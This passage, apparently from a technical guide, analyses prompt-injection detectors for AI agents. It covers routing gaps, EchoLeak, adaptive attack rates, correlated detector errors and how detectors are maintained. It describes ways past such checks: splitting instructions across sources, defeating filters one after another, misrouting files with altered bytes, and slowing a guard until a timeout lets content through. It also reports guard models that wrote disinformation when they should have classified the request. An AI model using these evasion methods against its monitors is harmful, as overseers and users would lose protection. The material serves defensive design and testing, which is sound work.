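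An email detector that read the whole bundle might still miss the instruction, because harmless text around an attack can lower a detector's score. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) scored a set of innocuously worded injections alone and then inside ordinary documents. ProtectAI v2's average score fell from 0.523 to 0.070. The instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary document text but 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding, so length wasn't the cause.

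The usual remedy is for software to split the email into its body, attachments and code blocks, then route each part to its own detector. Each step can fail. Suppose the software extracts the code sample correctly 95% of the time and the router recognises it as code 95% of the time. A code specialist that catches 60% of the attacks it receives then catches 0.95 × 0.95 × 60%, or 54%, of all such attacks. A general guard that catches 80% of the attacks it receives needs no router, so it catches 0.95 × 80%, or 76%. It still needs the extraction, because no guard can catch text in an attachment that the software never opened.

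Unpacking won't help every detector. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 that Biswas tested scored the same instructions below 0.05 with or without a document around them, so extracting the instructions would not have helped these models detect them. Software also can't cleanly separate a hostile sentence from the rest of its paragraph, and each extracted part is another chance for a false alarm.

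Converting content to a simpler format can also hide attacks. Chen and colleagues checked that every injection survived when they converted their web pages to Markdown, but detection dropped by 14 to 16 percentage points for three kinds of attack, including false claims about the agent's role. It dropped by only 4 points for attacks that openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. A builder who unpacks documents should therefore give the detector both the original file and the extracted text, since some evidence, such as the tiny type in the resumes described earlier, exists only in the original.

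Routing by language creates a similar gap. In 24.4% of Chen and colleagues' attacked pages, the injection and the page shared no language, and the most common combination was an English instruction on a page in another language. A router that picks a detector by the page's main language would send many of these injections to a detector for the wrong language.

In the logs, nested content appears as attachments and code blocks that the agent opened but that have no separate verdict. To find the gap before deployment, a builder can plant the same instruction in an email's body, in an attached document and in code inside that document, then compare the detection rates. Testing a clean copy of each version, as in Chen and colleagues' page pairs, gives the false-positive rates.

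### Files with the wrong label

A sender can name a script "notes.txt", and a router that relies on the name will send it to the wrong detector. Gmail has the same problem with malware, and Google's solution is the best-documented example of content routing at scale. Google's *Magika* (2024) describes a small model, also called Magika, that identifies each file's type from its contents and sends files from Gmail and Drive to the appropriate scanners. It was 50% more accurate than the handwritten rules it replaced. As a result, Google's specialised scanners for malicious documents could check 11% more files. The share of unidentified files fell to 3%, which was still billions of files a week because Google processed hundreds of billions.

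The research paper *Magika* (2024) estimates that several million files a day would otherwise have missed the scanners for Microsoft Office malware. It also describes the model's confidence thresholds, which are set separately for each file type so that 99% of the labels the model gives for that type are correct. When no type passes its threshold, the model returns a generic label, "text" or "unknown". A builder can send everything with a generic label to the general guard, as in the last column of the table above.

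InfoQ's *Magika 1.0* (2025) reported that the current version recognises more than 200 file types, twice as many as before. Google puts its average accuracy at about 99%, but accuracy might be lower for agents, which read a great deal of HTML, Markdown and generic text. The 2024 tests gave every type equal weight, and F1 was 94% for HTML, 92% for Markdown and 84% for generic text, compared with 100% for PDFs and 99% for Word files. The 2024 model also gave each file only one label, although a file can contain code in several languages or be valid in two formats at once.

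A builder can find mislabelled files by logging each file's declared type beside its detected type and counting the mismatches. When the two types differ, the safest response is to run the detectors for both.

Google's success with a model is compatible with the common advice to route by fixed rules, because the two routers do different jobs. The agent's own software records which tool produced an output, so a rule can use that fact without reading anything a stranger wrote. A file's true format is harder to establish, because the router has to infer it from bytes the sender chose. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) altered a few bytes of malware files and made Google's model, Magika, misidentify them 90% of the time, which sent them to unsuitable scanners. Google has since deployed a hardened version, and a well-resourced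 attacker succeeded against it only 20% of the time, even after changing almost four times as many bytes.

Model routers also vary in quality. With the same five experts, Mo and colleagues got macro F1 scores of 49 to 59 from four conventional routers and 68 to 71 from routers built on language models. A builder can limit the risk from a weak router by using rules to choose the channel and a model only for a file's contents.

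### Instructions split across two sources

An attacker can put half an instruction in an email and the other half on a web page, so that neither half looks like an attack. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), instructions split across separate tool outputs still succeeded in 40.7% to 47.6% of tests, depending on how much other text the outputs contained.

Better routing doesn't help here, because both halves of the attack can reach the right detector and each can be correctly judged harmless on its own. A general guard has the same gap if it reads one output at a time. Nothing unusual appears in the logs until the agent does something that the user's request doesn't explain. Testers therefore have to plant both halves, run the whole task and check what the agent did, since a test of the detectors alone would record two correct verdicts and miss the attack.

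One remedy is to let a guard read several recent outputs together, though this makes its inputs longer. Another is to check actions, because the halves can do harm outside the conversation only if a single tool call combines them.

### New channels and items with no detector

When a company connects its agent to a chat service, the agent immediately starts receiving messages from that service. If nobody has assigned a detector to those messages, many systems will let them through. The same thing happens when a router selects no expert, as RouteGuard's does for items it classifies as harmless, or when a detector crashes or times out.

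This gap is the easiest to find. The builder counts the outputs the agent read and those that received a verdict, and the two numbers should match. If the agent read 10,000 outputs and the log has 9,700 verdicts, 300 went unscreened, and sorting them by tool usually shows which routing rule is missing. Deployment software can also compare the list of connected tools with the routing rules and block startup if a tool has no detector.

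Sending unassigned items to a general guard closes the gap with little effort. In the running example, this raises detection on a new channel from zero to 80%, assuming the guard does as well there as on the other four channels. The builder still needs to test that assumption, because general guards can do badly on formats missing from their training data.

### MAS-Guard's experts and rules

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Oracle that routes entirely by rule, based only on the type of event. One expert checks the user's messages for injection, another checks tool results, and a third judges whether a proposed action fits the user's request. If several experts apply to an event, they run in parallel. All three are prompts for the same base model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, which is separate from the agent's own model.

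Each verdict leads to one of four responses: allow the event, send feedback so the agent can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block. When verdicts differ, the system applies the strictest one, without a vote or another model to decide. Because any one expert can flag an event on its own, the experts' false alarms add up.

The experts are specialized by position and threat. A single expert handles tool results from every channel, so the router doesn't have to distinguish an email from a code file. The expert's input also includes other recent tool results within a 16-message window, which gives it a chance to detect an instruction split between two of them.

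A second layer covers applications where several agents work together. The application's owner writes a contract for each agent, stating its role, the kinds of message it may handle and what it may do. Fixed rules check who is sending to whom, the message format and the agent's capabilities. Models then check whether a message's content fits the contracts.

Kachuee and colleagues tested the system on six benchmarks. ACIArena, TAMAS, AgentLeak and OmniLeak test groups of agents for hijacked instructions, collusion and leaks of private data. ASB tests whether a single agent can be made to use a malicious tool, and OverThink plants puzzles in retrieved text to make an agent do unnecessary reasoning. The system cut the attack success rate from 27.1% to 4.8% with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. Scores on harmless tasks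 fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

The next table shows what each layer contributed with GPT-5.6-Terra. The figures are attack success rates in percent, except for OmniLeak's, which measure how much data the attack exposed.

| Layers in use | ACIArena | AgentLeak | TAMAS | OmniLeak | ASB | OverThink | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 23.1 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 44.6 | 34.5 | 27.1 |
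| Fixed rules | 22.3 | 22.8 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 44.7 | 33.4 | 26.4 |
| Content checks against contracts | 12.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 21.7 |
| Experts | 23.8 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Experts and content checks | 12.0 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| All three | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

The experts provided most of the protection on ASB and OverThink, where attacks enter through a message or a tool result. They had little effect on ACIArena, where the content checks halved the attack success rate. In one TAMAS case, an attacker posing as a director turned a request about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The experts allowed it, and so did the fixed rules because the route and format were valid, but the content check blocked it. Fixed rules did little on their own because most of the attacks used permitted routes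 and ordinary formats.

The overall figures depend heavily on OverThink, which supplies 35% of the attack cases and more than half of the drop with GPT-5.6-Terra. Without it, the attack success rate falls from 23.0% to 7.5%, a cut of about two thirds. The contracts also gave MAS-Guard an advantage over the other defences in the study. Kachuee and colleagues had an AI assistant write them from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, and for AgentLeak the software filled in the permitted and forbidden data for every case. A real owner would have to write and maintain equally precise contracts. The study doesn't compare the three experts with one prompt that does all three jobs, so the results support layered checks more than specialised ones.

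MAS-Guard also has routing gaps. No expert examines descriptions of newly added tools, the agent's responses or text entering a retrieval database, and the local layer allows any event that has no expert. If checks in the second layer exceed their time limit, which was 45 seconds in most of the tests, the system cancels them and lets the event pass. The owner can choose to block messages between agents on an unlisted route, send feedback or let them pass. Kachuee and colleagues blocked them in most benchmarks but let them pass in ACIArena, because the software there created agent names and routes that they couldn't list in advance.

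Builders closing routing gaps often have to choose between blocking unknown content, which interrupts legitimate work, and letting it through unchecked. MAS-Guard's recording mode makes this choice easier because it logs what the system would have blocked but blocks nothing, so the owner can add missing routes before turning on blocking. The rule for tool calls has a better default. A call skips review only if the tool's definition explicitly marks the tool as read-only, so a tool with missing information gets checked.

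### EchoLeak and the gaps between filters

A chain of filters can fail even when every item reaches the filter meant for it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract confidential data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers and a browser policy restricting where content could load from.

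The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public disclosure in June, and said it knew of no customers who had been attacked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

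Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent. That calculation doesn't apply to EchoLeak, because its discoverers worked out how to pass each filter in turn. The case is weak evidence on whether to split detectors by channel, because the first filter was already looking for injection in the email and a general guard would have had to judge the same text. But it shows that testing each filter separately isn't enough.

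A test of the whole chain would plant an instruction in an email and a fake secret in the user's files, then check whether the secret leaves the system. The builder has to monitor the computers that send the agent's outgoing requests, which may not be the user's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research tool that began with an email. The outgoing request came from the service's own computers, so it might never have appeared in the user's browser or in the employer's logs.

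### Gaps in a general guard

A general guard avoids most routing errors, but it has gaps too, and they are harder to locate. When a router fails, the log has a missing verdict or the wrong detector's name, which a simple count will find. A general guard gives every item a verdict, so its log looks complete even if it misses nearly every attack of one kind.

Biswas found such a gap in four detectors, each with a threshold set for 1% false positives on ordinary prompts. The test used 150 documents with instructions that changed the form of the assistant's answer, for example by translating or encoding it. ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 both missed 69%, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%, and a general-purpose model acting as a judge missed 81%. Such instructions may do little damage themselves, but the misses were hard to detect from the scores. Across all the kinds of attack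 in the study, missed attacks scored 0.01 or lower on average, so a builder who sends only inputs with borderline scores to a second detector would let almost all of them through.

Standard checks can also hide the problem. Prompt Guard 2's calibration error was only 0.062 on one group of attacks mixed with harmless documents, which would pass an ordinary audit, but it was 0.907 on the attacks alone. The combined error was low because the harmless documents far outnumbered the attacks and the detector handled them well.

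A builder has to test each channel and each attacker goal separately to find these gaps, because the wording of a judge's prompt can cover some goals and leave out others, as Liu found. Four specialists would require much the same test set.

A general guard can serve as a fallback by checking either only the items that the router can't place or every item alongside the specialists. The first option adds few model calls but misses items sent to the wrong specialist. The second covers those items too, but adds a model call per item and raises more false alarms. In the running example, the router sends 90% of web items to the right specialist, and attacks in the rest are missed. Having the general guard check everything would raise web detection from 85.5% to 97.1% if its misses were independent of the web specialist's, or to 93.5% if it caught nothing that the web specialist missed. Biswas's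 results suggest that the gain would be closer to the lower figure, because detectors from two different companies missed the same kind of attack.

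## What an attacker gains from each design

In the office-assistant example, the narrow detectors miss 110 injected items a year and the general guard misses 200, if attackers keep to the same mix of channels. But an attacker who can choose the channel has no reason to keep to that mix. The code detector misses 40% of injected items, so if all 1,000 came through code, 400 would get past it, compared with 200 past the general guard.

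### The weakest channel

Detectors that each cover one channel stand side by side, and an attacker has to pass only one of them. A determined attacker's chance of success therefore depends on the worst detector:

attacker's best chance = highest miss rate on any channel the attacker can reach

That is 40% for the narrow detectors and 20% for the general guard. The average still matters if most attackers don't know which channel is weakest. The narrow detectors let more attacks through than the general guard only if code carries more than about 38% of all attacks, compared with 10% in the example. This assumes the attacks outside code keep their current proportions.

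The builder can remove this weakness by screening code with the general guard and keeping the other three narrow detectors. This lowers the highest miss rate to 20% and reduces misses on the original mix from 110 to 90.

Some attackers can reach only some channels. Anyone who knows the agent's email address can send it an email, but an attacker who wants to plant text in code has to get it into a project the agent works on. For an attacker limited to email, the narrow detector, with its 10% miss rate, is harder to get past than the general guard.

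A general guard has a different weakness because an attacker has only one boundary to learn. Wording that gets through in an email may also get through on a web page or in a bug report, while separate detectors may force the attacker to start again on each channel. Even with a general guard, an attack may not carry over, because the same detector can score the same instruction very differently depending on the text around it. A builder can check by taking each attack that succeeds on one channel and trying it on the others.

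### Repeated tries

Attackers can also try more than once. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one gets past the detector is:

1 − (detection rate)^tries

| Tries | General guard | Narrow code detector | Narrow web detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 99% | 40% |

In practice, an attacker's attempts are rarely independent. An attacker gains nothing by resending the same text to a detector that always gives it the same score, but can improve by learning from each failure. Chen and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, which showed that defences that withstand fixed attacks can still fail against attackers who adapt.

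Chen and colleagues measured the effect on seven browser agents, using 1,024 tasks from their web benchmark. Each attack began with the original injection. If it failed, an automated attacker revised it and tried again, up to 64 times. The figures are the shares of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns separate attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer from those that aimed to change something else, such as the user's files or messages.

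| Agent | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, answer only | Adapted, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
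| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Results on the original injections poorly predicted results after adaptation. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 at first, but was three times as vulnerable after the injections were adapted.

These figures measure the agents' own resistance, with no separate detector, so they don't show which guard design is better. The attacker could also run the agent in a sandbox, study each failure and retry from the same point, which most outside attackers can't do.

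Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with their narrow web detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of it. The software replaced any flagged page with a block notice.

| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded on the first try | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Succeeded within 8 tries | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Succeeded within 64 tries | 93.55% | 84.18% |
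| User's task completed on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections but gave much weaker protection against repeated tries. At least one of eight tries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with about 10% if each try had kept the first one's 1.37% chance. The detector also flagged 6.93% of clean pages, so the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks.

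The detector had let through the pages used in 848 of the 862 successful attacks. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, sometimes because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task. Users might not notice a successful attack, since the guarded agent still finished their task in 182 of the 194 cases where an attack changed something beyond its answer.

BrowseSafe-Guard raised the attacker's average number of tries from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failed search as 64. This matters most when a builder can limit tries, for example by blocking a sender after several flags, although an attacker with many addresses can get around this. Chen and colleagues didn't run the same test with a general guard, so we don't know whether one would have slowed the attacker more or less.

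### Detectors in series

Detectors are in series when they all read the same item and a flag from any of them blocks it. The attacker then needs one item that passes every detector. For two detectors with miss rates a and b:

joint miss rate if errors are independent = a × b

highest possible joint miss rate = the smaller of a and b

If the example's general guard and code detector both check all code and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%, of attacks. If the code detector misses every attack that the general guard misses, the pair misses 20%, and the code detector adds only running costs and false alarms.

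Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula in a discussion of software that detects break-ins:

joint miss rate = a × b + covariance

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one detector are also hard for the other, and negative when the detectors have opposite weaknesses. The invented figures below show how much this can matter. Half the attacks are plain and half are disguised, and the detectors' errors are independent within each kind. Code detectors A and B each miss 40% of attacks on average.

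| | Plain attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guard | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Code detector A | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Code detector B | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| General guard with A | 0.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| General guard with B | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

B complements the general guard much better than A does because it catches attacks the guard misses. The difference grows when the attacker sends only disguised attacks, with 24.5% getting past the guard and A, compared with 3.5% for the guard and B. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors by category of attack and warn that the two detectors with the best individual scores may not make the best pair.

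### Why errors coincide

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as engineers had hoped. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases.

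Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. Two programs, one from each university, failed together 325 times, although their individual failure rates implied about two.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes without consulting each other. Four assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when numerical precision is limited. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone. They caution that they tested only one application and that their result doesn't make multiple versions useless. Littlewood and Strigini report that systems using multiple versions were still much more reliable on average than single programs.

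*Diversity for Security*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes an analysis of 32 antivirus products on 1,599 malware samples. The analysis suggested that using more than one product could significantly improve detection.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested whether defences for language models tend to fail on the same attacks. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked it with harmful requests. These requests came from a simulated user, so the results are indirect evidence about injected content. With no safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded. One of the seven safeguards, a guard model, cut this to 3% on its own, while five of the other six had no clear effect.

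The researchers attacked each of the six weaker safeguards separately and counted the requests that got past all of them. That count predicted a 47% attack success rate against the six combined. The actual rate was 57%, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member.

Part of the gap between 47% and 57% probably comes from how the prediction was made. The automated attacks depended partly on luck, and a request counted towards the 47% only if six separate attacks all succeeded. Still, a builder who relied on the prediction would have expected too much from the combination.

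False refusals were also worse than predicted. With all seven safeguards, the model failed to answer 83% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, compared with the 60% predicted from the safeguards' separate results. Two of the safeguards changed how the model generated its answers, and combining them with the others caused new refusals. Detectors that only read an item and return a verdict wouldn't interact in this way.

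Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack with no safeguards to find out why different safeguards failed on the same requests. Success in one run had a correlation of 0.62 with success in another, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above 0.62. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easy to exploit regardless of the safeguard. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2, a model that resists attacks better.

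Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks show a similar overlap among agents. If success against each of the seven agents had been independent, about 127 of the 1,024 tasks would have been vulnerable in all seven. The actual number was 284, close to the maximum possible, because only 314 tasks were vulnerable in Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent. The attacker developed a separate injection for each agent, so the overlap doesn't show that a single injection could defeat them all.

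### Shared models and training data

Many supposedly separate detectors share a base model. RouteGuard's five experts started from the same small version of Qwen3Guard, and MAS-Guard's three experts are prompts for one version of Gemma 4. If the base model fails to recognise some kind of disguise, every detector built on that model may miss attacks disguised that way. Detectors built on different models could also share gaps if they were trained on the same collection of attacks.

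General tests of language models give this concern some support. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher when the models came from the same company and, on a leaderboard that listed architectures, when they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after adjusting for these factors, so buying detectors from two leading companies might not remove the overlap in their errors.

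Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't apply directly to guards, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while a detector can miss an attack only by calling it safe. The relevant measure for guards is how often two detectors miss the same attack.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on each of 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and the study suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some correlation would appear even among models with nothing in common.

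Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the tiny failure rates that life-critical software requires. Injection detectors fail often enough that a builder can measure directly how much their misses overlap. The builder can run two detectors on the same attacks and compare the share that both miss with the product of their miss rates and with the smaller of the two rates.

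In the WAInjectBench email results described earlier, nine of the 31 malicious messages (29%) got past both PromptArmor and DataSentinel. That is close to the 28% expected if their errors were independent, and well below the 45% expected if they overlapped as much as possible, which is PromptArmor's own miss rate. With only 31 messages this is weak evidence, but it shows that detectors can complement each other. To find out whether a shared base model matters, a builder would have to train detectors from the same and different base models on the same data, then compare how often they miss the same attacks.

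### Attacks on the guard itself

A guard built from a language model can also be vulnerable to injection, because it must read the hostile text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models. At least two, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, sometimes wrote harmful material, including disinformation articles, instead of classifying the request.

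*SoK* (2025), a review of guards against jailbreaks, found that 203 injection samples did not stop the language-model guards it tested from operating. But the samples came from a public collection, and an attacker who adapts to a particular guard might do better. Attackers have fewer ways to reach action checks that never read tool outputs, like Claude Code's.

An attacker may also try to make the guard slow instead of wrong. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that hostile content can make a guard reason far longer than normal before it reaches a verdict. Hostile text developed against one open guard also made eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, generate 13 to 63 times as much text. This is more direct evidence of a shared weakness than the question-answering tests provide, although it concerns delay rather than missed attacks.

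In complete agent systems, the longest delays were 18 to 148 times the normal time. At the top of that range, a two-second check would take almost five minutes. More capable guard models sometimes took even longer. The attack exploits written reasoning. A small classifier that returns only a score is much less exposed because its work depends mainly on input length.

Zhou and colleagues found that a time limit on the guard doesn't solve the problem. If the software lets content through when time runs out, an attacker can get past the guard by slowing it down. If the software blocks the content, the attacker can use the same delay to stop legitimate work.

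The damage also depends on how the builder deploys the guards. One hostile document can delay every agent that relies on the same general guard, whichever channels they are reading. Narrow detectors can confine the delay to one channel, but only if each has its own computing capacity. If the detectors are different prompts for one model on one server, their requests could all end up in the same queue.

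Narrow detectors add another risk, because each may need its own parser (the code that opens and interprets a file), software libraries and update process. A detector that renders PDFs has to open files from strangers, and a flaw in the renderer could let an attacker use one of those files to take over the detector. If each detector had an independent 2% chance per year of a serious flaw, four detectors would have a 7.8% chance per year of at least one such flaw. Knight and Leveson note that backup hardware components can likewise lower a system's overall reliability by adding parts that can fail.

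A general guard avoids some of this extra software, but it still needs something to extract text from PDFs and email attachments. With either design, the builder can run the parsers and detectors in isolated processes that have no mailbox passwords or network access. An attacker who takes over one of these processes with a malicious file could then falsify its output but couldn't use it to read the user's mail or send data out.

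## Keeping the detectors current

A detector that works at launch can fail later because attackers change their wording or a tool starts returning data in a new format. Under either design, someone has to collect new attacks, retrain, reset thresholds, check that retraining hasn't weakened earlier abilities, and respond to users whose harmless content was blocked.

### How quickly guards fall behind

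The best recent evidence comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a general guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor provides for screening chatbot conversations. Sangfor deployed a new version on March 30, 2026. Over the next two months or so, the guard had to learn 15 kinds of threat that emerged. Sangfor's staff had handled three or four a month when working by hand.

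Ming and colleagues tested the March version on six of these threats, and its F1 ranged from 21.6 to 84.1. They picked threats that had got past the guard, so the scores show how quickly new gaps appear but don't measure how far average detection fell. They studied what people type to chatbots, and injected content may change at a different pace.

A guard can also become outdated by blocking too much. The March version caught 97% of harmful requests framed as role-play, but it also flagged 67% of harmless role-play, which users would have noticed before any attacker did.

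To measure properly how a detector ages, testers need dated attacks, so they can train it on earlier ones and test it on later ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, but they all date from 2023. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites tests in which detectors got substantially worse over time, and proposes an alarm that signals when incoming attacks have changed enough to justify recalibration. Chen and colleagues' dated web injections would allow the same test on content that agents read.

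Release dates are a cruder guide. In Liu's AgentDojo test, none of the six detectors from 2023 and 2024 caught more than 28% of injections at a 1% false positive rate, while three of the four from 2026 caught more than 70%. But AgentDojo dates from 2024, and some of the newer detectors were built for agents, so training data probably explains more of the gap than age does.

### Noticing new attacks

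Sangfor learns of new threats from customers, its own testers, research papers and security forums. It also searches live traffic for unfamiliar content by comparing each conversation with the ten most similar examples in the training data:

novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over the 10 nearest training examples

The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores, groups similar ones, and alerts a person when a group reaches 30 conversations.

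This method works better for common threats than for rare ones. If 30 similar attacks are spread evenly over four channels, one search of all traffic reaches the limit, but a separate search of each channel finds only seven or eight. Builders with narrow detectors should therefore pool traffic from all their channels for this search. Even then, it may miss attacks as rare as the ones Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub.

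The search also has to take meaning into account. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when a prompt looks unusual. Two new categories of misinformation never triggered an update because the text read like ordinary traffic, and AdaptiveGuard's F1 on one of them was 18.8.

### Counting the work

Suppose the office assistant's builder has to respond to 12 new kinds of attack in a year. Eight work in one channel each, and four work in all four channels.

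| Work in a year | Four narrow detectors | One general guard |
|---|---|---|
| Channel test sets to maintain | 4 | 4 |
| Retrainings | 24 | 12 |
| Tests of one model on one channel | 24 | 48 |
| Threshold resets | 24 | 12, or 48 with a threshold for each channel |
| Router tests | After every routing change | None |
| False alarms to review, at 1% of 1,000 items a day | 10 a day | 10 a day |

The narrow detectors need twice as much retraining as the general guard, but half as much testing. An attack that works in every channel requires retraining all four detectors. The general guard needs only one retraining for any attack, but that retraining can change its verdicts in every channel, so the builder has to retest all four.

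Which design takes less work to keep current depends on how often attacks cross channels. If each of the 12 attacks stayed in one channel, either design would need 12 retrainings, but the narrow detectors would need 12 tests and the general guard 48. If every attack crossed all the channels, either design would need 48 tests, but the narrow detectors would need 48 retrainings and the general guard 12.

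The extra tests cost little to run. Screening 4,000 harmless items would cost less than a dollar at the $0.18 per 1,000 pages that Chen and colleagues report for their small web detector. The main expense is paying people to label new items and work out why a test failed.

Builders can sometimes fix a detector by changing its threshold instead of retraining it. The general-purpose judge that missed 81% of one kind of attack in Biswas's tests still had an AUC of 0.91, so it usually gave attacks higher scores than harmless documents. Its threshold came from ordinary prompts and was too high for documents. A builder can check AUC on the new content first and retrain only if the detector no longer ranks attacks above harmless items.

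Liu's tests on PIGuard showed that formatting alone can cause false alarms, so an update to the software that converts pages to text could change a detector's false-positive rate. With narrow detectors, the builder would retest only the affected channel. The same is true of a general guard if the builder fixes the problem by setting a threshold for that channel, but retraining the guard would mean retesting the other channels too.

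### Adding threats without losing old skills

When a team trains an existing model only on new examples, the model's performance on old threats can drop sharply, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The training changes parameters that the model also uses to detect old threats, and nothing in the training preserves what the model learned before.

Mo and colleagues tested whether RouteGuard, their system of a router and five experts, avoids it. They introduced five domains in turn: agent safety, physical harm, social risks, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct. For comparison, they fine-tuned single Qwen3Guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on each of the domains in sequence.

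RouteGuard trains a new 0.6B expert for each domain and freezes the earlier ones. It then retrains the router on a 20% sample of the data from all the domains introduced so far. By the last stage, that sample would contain about 4,100 conversations if it came from the benchmark's training data.

The single models got worse at identifying types of violation as more domains were added, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance. Mo and colleagues don't quantify the difference in their discussion.

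Sequential fine-tuning isn't a fair baseline for most teams. RouteGuard's router was trained on old examples at every stage, while the single models were trained only on new ones. A fairer test would give the single model the same 20% sample of old data, or retrain it on everything. Mo and colleagues did neither in this experiment, though their main results show that a single model trained on all the data at once comes close to RouteGuard overall. They argue that full retraining is too expensive, but this is doubtful for guards of this size.

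Sangfor retrains its 1.7B guard from the base model each time, on all the data it has kept. One training run takes about six hours on eight H100 graphics processors. These are the F1 scores for the six threats:

| Threat, in the order Sangfor added it | March version | After its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
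| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The model's score on each threat fell by no more than 0.6 points after the update that added it. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor and the test data came from its traffic, but the final version also scored 92 to 97 on attacks reproduced from three published methods. A single model can evidently continue to learn if its owner keeps the old data.

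Sangfor's release rule is a useful model for regression tests. A new version ships if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and its score on each earlier threat has dropped by no more than 5 points. A version that scores below 90 on the new threat goes back for new training data, and any other version that fails gets a corrective round of training. The rule compares each version only with the previous one, so six drops of 5 points could add up to 30 without breaking it. Builders should therefore also compare each version with a fixed baseline. Broad tests matter too, because the gambling update lowered the guard's F1 on a public moderation benchmark from 77.8 to 73.8, though the next update recovered most of the loss.

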